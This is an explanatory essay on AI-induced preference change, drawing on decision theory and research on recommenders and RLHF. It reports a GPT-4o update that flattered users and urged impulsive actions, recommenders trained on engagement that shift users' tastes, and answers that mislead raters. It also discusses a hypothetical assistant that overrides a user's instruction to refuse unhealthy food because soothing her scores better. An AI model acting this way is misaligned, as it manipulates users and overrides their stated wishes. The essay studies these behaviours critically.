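# Telling information-driven belief change from non-rational preference change caused by AI

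## What is the difference between changing a belief and changing a preference?

Artificial intelligence now picks much of what people see online, including the products at the top of a shop's page, the next video, and the wording of a chatbot's answer. What people see affects what they choose. For example, one customer may learn that an appliance outlasts another and buy it. A second customer may see the same appliance every day for a month, learn nothing about it, and end up wanting it anyway. Roughly speaking, the first customer changed a belief and the second changed a preference. The first change is easy to defend, but the second looks worse. The difference matters for design because, as Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), AI systems help shape what people want rather than only serving the wants they already have.

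### Beliefs, preferences and utility

A belief is something a person takes to be true or probable about the world, such as that a coffee mug is on the desk, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). A preference is a person's ranking of options or outcomes. The encyclopedia's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, so "Ana prefers tea to coffee" is a different claim from "tea is better than coffee."

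According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is as the person believes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it. Suppose someone believes that a new coffee maker will last, and also wants it to, but it breaks within a week. The belief was false, whereas the desire was unsatisfied but not false.

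People's actions depend on both their beliefs and their preferences. A person who expects rain will take an umbrella only if they also think umbrellas keep water off and would rather stay dry. If any one of these changes, they may leave the umbrella at home, and an observer who sees only that choice cannot tell which one changed.

Many preferences rest on beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who thinks that fluoride prevents cavities may prefer fluoride toothpaste. If they stop believing this, they may drop the preference, even though they want healthy teeth as much as before. Their preference for the toothpaste is a derived preference, which is a ranking of options that follows from more basic preferences together with beliefs. A fundamental preference ranks outcomes for their own sake and does not depend on beliefs about what leads to what. One rough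 way to find a person's fundamental preferences is to keep asking "why?" until they can only answer that they just like one thing more than another. One person may want healthy teeth for their own sake, while another may want them to avoid dentists' bills.

An information-driven change is a change in derived preferences that follows from updating beliefs on evidence while fundamental preferences stay fixed. The last condition excludes cases where information changes what someone cares about without justifying the change. For example, news of a death in the family can leave someone with no taste for parties, but a dislike of parties doesn't follow logically from the death.

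Decision theory gives beliefs and fundamental preferences separate places in one formula. Utility is a number for how strongly a person values an outcome relative to others. The expected utility of an option, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out, is a sum over its possible outcomes:

$$EU = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an outcome, $p_i$ is the probability the person assigns to it if they take the option, and $u(x_i)$ is its utility. Under the theory, a person should take the option with the highest total. The person's beliefs are represented by $p$, and their fundamental preferences by $u$.

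People often do not choose this way, and the theory's defenders mostly offer it as a standard of rational choice. It is still useful because anyone who uses it to explain a changed choice must state which term changed. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a utility of 10 is meaningful only in comparison with the utilities of other outcomes.

### One purchase, two causes

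A shopper owns coffee maker A, which is worth 6 to them for certain. They could buy coffee maker B, which would be worth 10 if it lasts and 0 if it breaks. (These invented numbers already take the price into account.) The shopper thinks B has a 0.4 chance of lasting, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. That is less than 6, so the shopper keeps A.

Then an AI assistant shows the shopper some test results, and the shopper's estimate of the chance that B lasts goes up to 0.8. B is now worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the shopper buys it. This is an information-driven change, because the test results changed the shopper's estimate and the utilities stayed the same.

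Suppose instead that there are no test results, so the estimated chance that B lasts stays at 0.4. But for weeks the shopper sees attractive images of B on other people's kitchen counters, until a B that lasts is worth 20 to them. Its expected utility is now 0.4 × 20 = 8, and the shopper buys it.

The shopper buys B in both cases, and its expected utility is the same, but B overtakes A for different reasons. At the original utilities, B must have at least a 0.6 chance of lasting to match A, because 0.6 × 10 = 6. The test results raise the shopper's estimate of that chance above 0.6. The images raise the utility of a lasting B from 10 to 20, which lowers the threshold to 0.3, because 0.3 × 20 = 6, without changing the shopper's estimate.

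A change of this sort in the strength of a preference counts as a change in fundamental preference, even when the order of the outcomes stays the same. The shopper ranks a lasting B above A, and A above a broken B, both before and after seeing the images. But strength of preference affects choices that involve risk. Suppose the shopper can either keep A or take a fair coin toss between a B that will certainly last and a B that will certainly break. Before the images, the toss is worth 5 and the shopper would rather keep A. Afterwards, it is worth 10 and they would take the toss. The shopper knows the odds both times, so a change in belief about B's durability can't explain the switch.

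The story also assumes that the images gave the shopper no information, such as a hint that B makes better coffee or that guests will admire it. Real advertising usually conveys some information, and some economists have argued that every apparent change of taste is really a change in information.

### What changed, and how it changed

There is a third way to sell the machine. The assistant has no test results, but it tells the shopper warmly and confidently, day after day, that B is built to last. The shopper's estimate creeps up to 0.8, B is worth 8, and the shopper buys it. In the formula this is indistinguishable from the case with the test results, since the same probability moved by the same amount. Yet the shopper has hardly any more ground for the belief than before. (The assistant's first assurance might be some evidence, if it is usually right about coffee makers. The twentieth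 adds nothing.)

So we have to ask both whether a belief or a fundamental preference changed, and whether it changed through reasons the person took in or through a process that supplied none. Any belief or preference that changes without reasons has changed non-rationally. Together, these questions give four combinations.

| What changed | By reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A shopper reads durability tests and concludes that coffee maker B will probably last. | Someone hears a rumour so many times that it starts to seem true. |
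| Fundamental preference | Someone who minds cruelty to dogs but not to pigs looks for a relevant difference, finds none, and comes to mind both. | Someone hears a song in every shop for a month and comes to like it. |

The familiar contrast between informing people and working on their tastes covers only the top-left and bottom-right cells. The other two cause more trouble because asking only whether a belief changed misclassifies both.

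Beliefs usually come from evidence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief* describes the belief that it is raining as typically the result of something like seeing rain. This allows for beliefs that form in other ways, which AI systems may be able to use. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted decisions, a personalised AI gained influence over participants without offering new evidence, and the researchers detected no matching change in what participants thought of the AI. But they measured behaviour, so it is harder to tell whether participants' beliefs changed or only their willingness to go along with the AI.

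The case of the pigs is contested for a different reason. David Hume held that reason alone cannot oppose a passion, and philosophers who follow him conclude that a preference can be rationally criticized only if it rests on a false belief or is inconsistent with the person's other preferences. On that view, someone who minds one kind of cruelty and not the other is making no mistake. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) take a less strict view. They hold that people reflect on what they value and reconsider it, and that this is one of the ordinary ways in which preferences change. They distinguish this from cases where new beliefs change only what is useful as a means.

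Even a strict Humean should accept that a change in fundamental preference can be rational. Someone who discovers that they prefer the beach to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the beach has a reason to give up one of those preferences, even though they have learned nothing new about holidays. Which other changes in fundamental preference can be rational depends on how far one thinks reasons apply to preferences.

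Calling a change "non-rational" is not a criticism. Food preferences seem to come partly from habituation, and people rarely come to like olives because of an argument. People often endorse such changes, meaning that they accept them after considering how they came about. A change based on reasons, however, can result from deception. If the assistant had invented its test results, the shopper would still have revised a belief by reasoning soundly from what looked like good evidence, and the fault would have been the assistant's lie.

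Writers on persuasion draw a similar line, but they focus on the persuader. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes rational persuasion as working "through reason, evidence, and sound argument", and manipulation as intentionally and covertly exploiting weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Both definitions require someone with an intention, but the changes in the right-hand column of the table can happen without one. A song can grow on a customer although nobody planned it, and an AI system can change people's tastes as a side effect of doing something else.

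### Why training can reward either kind of change

A recommender system is software that selects which items to show a user, such as videos, posts or products. The goal is generally to maximise engagement, such as clicks, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues explain in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). For example, the code that the social network X published in January 2026 ranks posts by the predicted probability that a user will engage with them, according to the marketing trade site PPC Land.

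A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a vast body of writing to produce text. Developers then train the model further on feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the developers score them with a set of reward signals and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

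A reward function is the scoring rule that a system learns to maximise. Nobody can write down a rule for "a good answer", so developers commonly learn one from people. Raters pick the one they prefer of two answers. A separate model is fitted to those picks to score answers, on the assumption that raters choose the higher-scoring answer more often when the gap in scores is wider. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues called the most prominent method of its type in 2024.

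Recommenders and chatbots are both rewarded based on people's choices or ratings, which reflect a mix of beliefs and preferences. If the shop trains its assistant on sales of B, a sale gives the same training signal whether test results or repeated images led to it. Worryingly, repeated images, if they work, would also sell a bad coffee maker, while honest test results sell B only if it did well in the tests.

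Carroll and colleagues pointed out that training a recommender for long-term engagement creates an incentive to shift users' preferences so that they become easier to satisfy. Some preferences may be easier to satisfy because the platform has more material for them, or because people with a strong taste for one thing click more than people with mild tastes. AI researchers use the term "preference shift" for a change over time in the preferences they infer from a user's behaviour. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative shifting happens in practice.

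Something similar happens with beliefs, because raters can score only what they believe the system did. Training on their ratings therefore rewards whatever looks good to them, as Lang, Foote and colleagues show in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). An answer that a rater cannot tell is misleading may score as well as a correct one.

OpenAI encountered this problem in practice in April 2025, when its GPT-4o model became noticeably more sycophantic after an update. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after launch, and later wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. Its pre-launch tests had looked good, partly because users who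 tried the model liked it.

Feedback of this sort often arrives after the AI has already influenced the person giving it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "cognitive state" for everything in a person's mind that affects how they judge an AI system's actions, including beliefs, preferences and emotions. When a recommender trains on clicks, each click reflects the user's cognitive state at that moment, which the recommender's earlier recommendations may have helped to produce. The shopper who has spent weeks looking at images of B will report a good purchase (8 against 6), but by the utilities they had a month earlier, with the same 0.4 chance that B lasts, it was a bad one (4 against 6).

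## When would a person endorse a change in what they want?

The shopper who spent weeks looking at pictures of coffee maker B is glad to own it, but it was a bad buy by the preferences the shopper had a month earlier. Whether the pictures harmed the shopper depends on which of these judgements counts. Some preference changes don't raise this problem, because the person in effect agreed to them beforehand.

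### The ranking a person already had

Someone who is content with coffee maker A may still think, "If good tests showed that B lasts, I'd buy B." That thought is part of how they rank the two machines today. Let $E$ be a piece of evidence that the person might come across. The value they give to an option $a$, supposing that $E$ is true, is

$$V_E(a) = \sum_s p(s \mid E)\, u(a, s)$$

Here $s$ ranges over the ways the world might be, such as "B lasts" and "B breaks". The term $p(s \mid E)$ is the probability the person gives to $s$ supposing $E$ is true, and $u(a, s)$ is the utility of what they get from $a$ if $s$ holds. Both describe the person as they were before the influence. Ranking the options by $V_E$ gives the person's ranking conditional on $E$. A change is information-driven if the person's ranking after learning $E$ matches the conditional ranking they had before.

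Take the shopper who saw test results. They started with a 0.4 chance that B lasts. Suppose they also thought that a machine that lasts has a 0.9 chance of getting results this good, and a machine that breaks has a 0.15 chance. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities on evidence, then gives

$$p(\text{lasts} \mid E) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.36}{0.45} = 0.8$$

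Before seeing any tests, the shopper already held that if the tests gave these results, B would be worth 8 to them and A would be worth 6. The purchase matches that ranking.

Attractive photographs of B, by contrast, would turn up whether or not the machine lasts, so conditional on having seen them, the chance that it lasts is still 0.4 and B is still worth 4. The change fails the test because the old conditional ranking puts A first and the new ranking puts B first.

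The assistant that kept repeating that B is built to last also fails the test, which is encouraging because only a belief changed in that case. Suppose the assistant praises 90% of the machines that last and 60% of those that break. Its first assurance should raise the shopper's estimate of the probability that B will last from 0.4 to 0.5. That raises B's value to 5, still below A's. Repeating the assurance should not raise the estimate further. The shopper's actual estimate of 0.8 is well above what they would earlier have thought the assurances justified.

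But a match on one purchase proves little. If the shopper sees both the test results and the pictures, B ends up worth 0.8 × 20 = 16. They buy it, which matches their conditional ranking, so the purchase doesn't reveal the effect of the pictures. A coin toss between a lasting B and a broken one does reveal it, because the shopper now accepts that gamble but would reject it under their conditional ranking. The whole ranking has to match, including the ranking of gambles.

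Even a perfect match can be a coincidence. Suppose the shopper hasn't read the test results, but the assurances raise the estimate to exactly 0.8. To count as information-driven, the change must also be caused by the person taking in $E$.

The test assumes that $E$ is true, since a shopper taken in by invented results would otherwise pass. It also assumes that nobody picked $E$ to mislead, since a shop can show three good test results and leave out seven bad ones. The person also has to be able to update on $E$, which is doubtful for experiences such as parenthood that people may be unable to imagine in advance. And they may not have a conditional ranking to match. Kanwal and Tran review decision research in which people often form their preferences on the spot, and form different ones depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or price the options. Someone who has never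 thought about coffee makers may have no settled view of what they'd want if the tests came out well.

An acquired taste for olives also fails the test, but few people mind having one. To find out whether such a change is welcome, we have to choose whom to ask from several candidates.

### The earlier self

The obvious choice is to ask the person as they were before interacting with the AI system, because their judgement is at least free of its influence. The conditional ranking already relies on this earlier self, since it keeps their utilities and updates only their beliefs.

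But a person's earlier self can be wrong about what matters, and an AI system that defers to that self may keep the person from learning better. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers fit its reward function to what a user called Charlie wants at the outset. Charlie approves of some unhealthy patterns of thought, so the chatbot encourages them, even if he would have come to question them later. They also adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although poetry won't make him happy. If an assistant motivates him to write, he becomes a poet and finds that he hates it. An assistant that still followed his original wish would then push him to continue a life he no longer wants.

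One could instead ask the earlier self whether they would accept the change itself. The would-be poet might say, "I know I may come to hate it, and I want to do it anyway." This question is better because people can foresee some changes in themselves and agree to them. But they can't foresee all of them, and the changes that matter most to Charlie are the ones whose point he can't yet see.

### The later self

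One argument for favouring the later self's judgment is that people's wants often improve with experience, and someone who has lived with a change knows more about it. A person who eats olives can judge them better than they could before they had tried one.

Carroll and colleagues introduce a formal model of changing preferences with a story that shows what can go wrong. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse if she later asks for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfies her more than endless encouragement to eat vegetables. It therefore ignores her original request and routinely supports her in eating badly. Alice ends up truly satisfied and approves of what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified by it when she made the request.

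Final Alice's approval is a product of the influence she is judging. Any influence strong enough to make people like its results would therefore pass this standard, and stronger influences would pass more reliably.

It is unclear from the story what the soothing changed. Alice may be content because she now mistakenly believes that her diet is harmless. If so, someone can show her the medical facts and see whether she then agrees with her earlier self. Or she may believe that the diet is harmful and no longer mind, in which case there may be no mistake to correct.

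It would be fairer to final Alice to tell her how she came to feel this way before asking whether she endorses the change. She might well be angry to learn that the assistant calmed her because doing so scored better. But she might not mind, since a person who no longer worries about her health has less reason to resent whatever stopped the worrying.

### A better-informed self

Perhaps neither Alice is a good judge, and we should ask what she would want if she knew more. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by crazy88 and a co-author, gives the example of a thirsty person who wants to drink from a glass that they think holds water but that holds bleach. It reviews attempts to define what is good for someone by what an improved version of them would want. The economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned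 very carefully and were in "a state of mind most conducive to rational choice". The philosopher Peter Railton asked instead what the informed self would want the actual person to want. This avoids the silly result that the actual person shouldn't want to look up when a film starts, just because someone who knew everything would have no wish to.

The bleach case is easy because correcting the belief is enough. A commenter on the article describes how an AI system might do this. It would separate a person's fundamental preferences from their factual beliefs, substitute its own better beliefs, and work out the choice again. This is the conditional ranking with a large body of evidence as $E$. The commenter adds that human decision-making is messy and extracting a coherent utility function from it would be hard.

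Richard Brandt went further and tried to use facts to criticise fundamental preferences too. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed a procedure called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind in an "ideally vivid" way and at a suitable time. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt excluded the prestige of a speaker, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificial relaxation because each could covertly introduce somebody's values. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive this procedure or arise from it, and irrational if it would fade.

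Brandt was thinking of desires such as a craving for condensed milk, an example Adrian Piper works through in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*. A baby associates condensed milk with comfort, and the adult still craves it and neglects friends who could offer better comfort. Dwelling on the difference between comfort and condensed milk should weaken the craving. Similarly, the shopper could remind themselves daily that the sunlit kitchen in the pictures of B doesn't come with the machine. If the utility of a lasting B then fell from 20 back to 10, the pictures would have given the shopper an irrational desire in Brandt's sense. This test is attractive because it lets us say more about a change in fundamental preference than that it happened.

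The pictures also worked through repeated, vivid presentation. Sennett objects that repetition, vividness and timing have no special connection with grasping a fact, and that Brandt has no good reason to allow them while banning relaxation. Piper similarly argues that Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation. If I picture a car crash every morning, I may stop wanting to drive without having learned anything about the risk. How one pictures the facts also matters. Kanwal and Tran mention the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear the chance of survival than when they hear the matching chance of death, and we cannot tell from "ideally vivid" which description to dwell on.

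Brandt's defenders can say that some knowledge needs vividness. A smoker who can recite the statistics on lung disease may have little idea of what the disease is like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, makes the related point that a desire based on a wrong impression of an option is, in a sense, a desire for something else. This seems right, but it only justifies getting an accurate impression once, not repeating it until the desire disappears.

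Brandt's procedure also condemns either too much or too little. He saw that, on a loose reading, it would make almost any learned liking irrational, including a fondness for Christmas carols or affection for one's mother, because enough reflection on its origins could conceivably wear it down. His answer was to count a desire as irrational only if the procedure would actually diminish it. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, replies that "would actually" is just as hypothetical as "conceivably". That reply seems too quick, because a glass that would break if dropped is different from one that might conceivably break, even if nobody drops either.

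The opposite problem, which is harder to answer, is that Brandt's test counts desires as rational if no facts can change them. Brandt accepted this for desires that people learn firmly at an early age. Sennett points out that a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger then has a rational desire to go on eating. An AI's influence could likewise pass the test simply by instilling a desire too firmly for facts to change. Sennett suggests a third category for desires that facts don't affect, which are neither rational nor irrational. This category fits the shopper better. If the reminders about the kitchen do nothing, that shows the liking is hard to change, not that the shopper has good reason for it.

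#### Can anyone be fully informed?

Other critics doubt that the informed self makes sense at all. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach "unworkable". To compare the lives open to you, you would need an accurate impression of what each is like from the inside, but gaining one impression can prevent you from gaining another. In Sobel's example, after sampling a few possible first kisses, you can no longer experience the next one as someone who has never kissed anyone. Erasing your memory between samples doesn't obviously help, because when the memories come back you must judge all the lives from a point of view that none of them contained. David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb also raised versions of this problem.

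Sobel also noticed that a person's outlook changes over time, so each moment has its own informed self, and these selves may give conflicting advice. This brings back the original problem for Alice. Even with all the facts, initial Alice may still want to be healthy and final Alice may still not mind if she isn't. Crazy88 and the co-author suggest simulating many informed versions of the person and letting them vote and bargain, though they concede that the outcome could depend on which versions are included.

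Rosati adds that people may not care what their informed selves want. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, gives the example of someone who tactlessly points out their friends' faults. The informed self needs empathy to appreciate the discomfort this causes. If the actual person has no empathy, they have no more reason to obey that self than someone who hates chocolate has to obey an imaginary self who loves it. Rosati also doubts that one informed self could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of cheerful obtuseness and still have a personality of its own from which to choose between them.

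These objections count most against the demand for *full* information. Norlin observes that one could ask only for what a person is capable of knowing, and that Rosati's own standard is similarly modest, requiring someone free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of the debate by the writer Gwern, mentions a similar reply from Stephen Campbell, who thinks that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, as when people compare flavours of ice cream. In 2009, Sobel still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible theory of well-being available, despite the objections he had helped to raise.

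For an assistant like Alice's, the modest standard is the usable one. It requires that she be calm, know what her diet is doing to her, and know what the assistant's training rewarded. But someone still has to choose the standard. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several candidates, including full information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, and the end point of a process of reflection. These can disagree, so a company that picks one for its users is deciding for them what is good for them.

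### Preferences about preferences

Alice's first request was an attempt to control what she would want later. She had a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how they should change. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that we can distinguish welcome shifts from unwelcome ones only if we know a person's meta-preferences.

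Suppose one user dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on the cooking. This person would welcome a recommender that slowly changed their taste by showing them mushroom recipes. Another user might dislike mushrooms and be happy that way. The same recipes could produce the same change in both. As Ashton and Franklin put it, "Causal analysis alone won't cut it", because even a complete record of causes would not show which change was welcome.

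A person can have preferences about what they enjoy now, what they will enjoy in future, and how their preferences change. Someone with a guilty pleasure may wish they didn't enjoy a film, without wanting to stop enjoying it in future. Someone who hates mushrooms might be pleased to start liking them by learning to cook, but displeased if the change came from seeing mushrooms flash up between videos. A person could even prefer to change only for reasons. The difference between information-driven and non-rational change would then matter because of their own preference, rather than because a philosopher considers it important.

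Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask users for consent. Just as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content, a recommender that could predict how an item would change a user's preferences might warn the user about that change. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let them reject any that they don't want.

This approach has two difficulties. Most people have no meta-preference about most things, so a shopper who has never wondered how much to care about coffee makers has none to consult. More seriously, an AI system can also influence meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin think these are more stable than ordinary preferences, so a nearby burger restaurant may change what you want for lunch but not your wish to be healthy. They admit that a recommender could target the meta-preference first so that the rest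 of the change would look welcome, and they leave open how easy this would be. Something like this seems to have happened to Alice, who lost the wish to be a person who eats well.

Considering preferences about meta-preferences gives the system one more thing to influence. Another option is to require the system to respect the meta-preferences the user had at the start. This is probably the best available protection against Alice's assistant, but it brings back the problem with Charlie, who may have wanted to stay as he was.

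### Taking part in the change

Carroll and colleagues noticed that they could make an objectionable influence in one of their examples look desirable by changing the story and keeping the numbers the same. If so, a record of who preferred what, and when, leaves something out. In *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, Nora Ammann looks for the missing information in how the change happens. Ammann wants AI systems neither to cause illegitimate changes in people's values (roughly, their fundamental preferences) nor to prevent legitimate ones. Ammann's workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* defends the same two requirements.

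In this account, a change is illegitimate when something seriously impedes the person's ability to direct the change and correct it along the way. Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. A man finds it boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks, goes to concerts and gradually comes to love it. He could have stopped at any time. A woman comes to love jazz because she has joined a cult that venerates it and uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members. Both end up with the same taste, so the taste itself can't be what makes her change illegitimate.

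The man's suspicion matters. Ammann takes from the philosopher Agnes Callard the idea of a proleptic reason, one that rests on a value the person can as yet only partly grasp. This would let a fundamental preference change for reasons even though the conditional ranking doesn't contain the result. It also explains what is wrong with Charlie's chatbot, which reinforces his present habits of thought and so hinders a change he might have directed himself.

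A recommender that shows someone videos about the joys of jazz is a harder case. Ammann finds it partly legitimate and partly not, because the viewer didn't set out to change but nobody coerced them. *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, a later post in the sequence, is more critical of platforms that steer their users for profit. The users take no meaningful part in such a change, and the ordering of recommendations makes it harder for them to change course. Ammann imagines an assistant that gets better at predicting its user's meals by narrowing their tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries. The user loses a richer set of preferences, even if no one intended it.

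This account handles Alice's case well, because she tried to steer her own future by telling the assistant to refuse her, and it overrode the instruction. How it applies to habituation is less clear. A customer who comes to like a song after hearing it in every shop plays no part in the change, yet it would be odd to call the change illegitimate in any sense that should worry us. Taking an active part doesn't guarantee much either. An assistant could ask its user to approve every small step towards a diet of burgers, and the user could approve each one, able to stop but never seeing a reason to. A researcher who had worked on the 2022 study of induced preference shifts commented on the post that even a wholly benevolent company would face this problem, since nobody knows how to specify exactly which changes are legitimate.

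### Where the tests disagree

| Question | A case it decides correctly | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new ranking match the old conditional one? | Repeated assurances raise a belief without evidence. | A new taste for olives fails, though the person may welcome it. |
| Would the earlier self accept the change? | Initial Alice rejects the soothing. | Charlie rejects a change that would help him. |
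| Does the later self accept it? | The olive eater is glad of the new taste. | Final Alice approves of the soothing. |
| Would a better-informed self accept it? | The thirsty person puts down the bleach. | A compulsion survives every fact. |
| Does it fit the person's meta-preferences? | The author who wants to like mushrooms comes to like them. | The system changes the meta-preference first. |
| Could the person direct and correct it? | The cult member could not. | The customer could not stop a song growing on them, and doesn't mind. |

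The first question is about how a change came about, and a change can fail it without harming anyone. The others are about whether the change is acceptable, and Alice's case shows why it is risky to ask only one of them. If Alice would accept the change both before and after it happened, while calm and aware of how the assistant works, there would be little left to object to. If her earlier and later judgments conflict, her original instruction has a good claim to settle the matter, because she gave it for exactly this situation.

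Carroll and colleagues consider a rule that lets an AI system influence a person only if every version of the person it could bring about would prefer the result to having no system at all. They found that in some cases this rule requires the system to do nothing. For Alice, the rule would forbid the soothing, and it might also forbid reminding her to eat her vegetables.

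## Do models of AI-induced preference shifts keep beliefs and preferences apart?

Most do not. To design an AI system that avoids unwelcome influence, engineers need a mathematical model of the user, and two changes can be distinguished only if the model records them in different variables. The best-known models put most of a person's beliefs in the same variable as their preferences, so they represent a shopper who read durability tests the same way as one who saw weeks of pictures. Several other models give beliefs a separate variable, but nearly all of them assume that the underlying preferences never change.

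### A preference vector inside a larger state

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to forecast, before deploying a recommender, how it would change its users. They represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$, and each item of content as another list $x$. The item's value to the user is $u_t^\top x$, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For example, if a user's weights are 3 for comedy and 1 for suspense, a film with two units of comedy and one of suspense is worth 7 to them.

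These preferences are part of a larger internal state, $z_t$, which contains everything that shapes the user's long-term behaviour. The forecasting method doesn't identify what else that state contains. A neural network is trained on records of what past users saw and chose. It predicts the user's next preferences, and a fixed formula turns that prediction into a probability for each possible choice.

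To check the guesses, the researchers needed users whose true preferences they could look up, so they simulated some. Each simulated user has preferences and an expectation about what the recommender will show them in future. Users drift towards preferences that the content they expect would satisfy. For example, someone who expected to see little but football might come to like it. The simulation therefore keeps a belief separate from preferences, but that belief is only about the feed, so users can't learn facts about the items themselves, such as that a coffee maker lasts.

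Carroll and colleagues didn't try to define a bad shift. They named some shifts that they considered fairly safe and measured how far a recommender departs from them. The crudest safe shift is no shift at all, where users keep their initial preferences $u_0$. The other is a "natural" shift. Ideally, this would be how preferences develop in an omniscient user, who has access to all content and can take it all in. No such user exists, so a user with a random recommender stands in for them. The distance from a safe shift is

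$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user picks under the recommender $\pi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over possible outcomes. Each term is the item's value under the user's actual preferences, minus its value under the preferences they would have had if those had developed safely. $D$ is large when people enjoy things they otherwise wouldn't have.

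The researchers trained recommenders by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error aimed at the highest total score over time. Some trained for engagement alone. Others trained for engagement plus the value of the chosen items under both kinds of safe preferences, which in effect penalises a large $D$. These are the average totals over 1,000 simulated runs:

| Value of the chosen items | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
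|---|---|---|
| Under the user's current preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Under the user's initial preferences | -0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under preferences shaped by a random recommender | -1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender moved users to a region of preference space where their choices were more predictable and engagement was higher. They ended up engaged by content that was worth nothing by their original standards. Measured from the initial preferences, $D$ was 7.49 − (−0.08) = 7.57. With the penalty it was −0.93, so the content would have suited the users' old selves slightly better than it suited their new ones. (A true distance can't be negative, so the name is a little loose.)

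The researchers describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, which might be significant for a company that depends on engagement. They also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, so the results show that the penalty can work, but not how often real recommenders shift people this way.

### The shopper who learned something

In this model, $x$ describes the coffee maker itself, not the shopper's beliefs about it. So if the shopper's opinion of coffee maker B improves, only $u$ can change.

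At first, A is worth 6 to the shopper and B is worth 4. After the test results, B is worth 8 and the shopper buys it. Relative to the initial preferences, the purchase adds 8 − 4 = 4 to $D$. If weeks of pictures raise B's value to 8 instead, the purchase still adds 4, so the penalty is the same whether the shopper learned something or was worn down.

This would affect what the recommender learns to do. The experiments gave the three values in the table equal weight. Suppose a random recommender would have left the shopper's preferences unchanged. Selling B then scores 8 + 4 + 4 = 16, whether the shopper was swayed by test results or by pictures, while leaving the shopper with A scores 6 + 6 + 6 = 18. A recommender with this objective would therefore score higher by hiding the test results, just as it would by hiding the pictures.

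If a random recommender sets the standard, what counts as natural depends on how common each kind of content is. A defender could point out that such a recommender might also have shown the test results, so the shopper's new opinion of B would count as natural, but it might equally have shown the pictures, and shops have more pictures than durability tests. The omniscient user would be a better standard, since they would certainly have read the tests, but this user is the same as the fully informed self and has all the same problems.

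A better repair would describe each machine as the shopper sees it. Let $x$ hold the shopper's estimate of the chance that B lasts, and let $u$ hold the utility of a B that lasts. The test results raise the estimate to 0.8 and leave the utility at 10, so the purchase adds 0.8 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = 0 to $D$. The pictures leave the estimate at 0.4 and raise the utility to 20, so the purchase adds 0.4 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 4, and only the pictures incur a penalty. However, the shopper's estimate isn't in the recommender's data, which include only what it showed and what the shopper picked. The repair would also fail to penalize the assistant that repeats that B is built to last, because those assurances change only the estimate.

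Carroll and colleagues saw part of this problem. They expected real people's preferences to depend on more beliefs than the simulation included, among them beliefs about the world, and thought their method might need much more, and more varied, data to capture the effects. Such data would probably improve the forecasts, but even a perfect forecast that the shopper will buy B may not show why.

### Dynamic Reward MDPs

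A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of an AI system that acts over time. The world is in some state $s$, the system takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with some probability. A reward function scores each step, and the system aims to maximize the expected total. The reward function stays the same, which is a problem if it represents the preferences of a person who can change.

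Carroll and colleagues removed this restriction in 2024. Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\} \rangle$$

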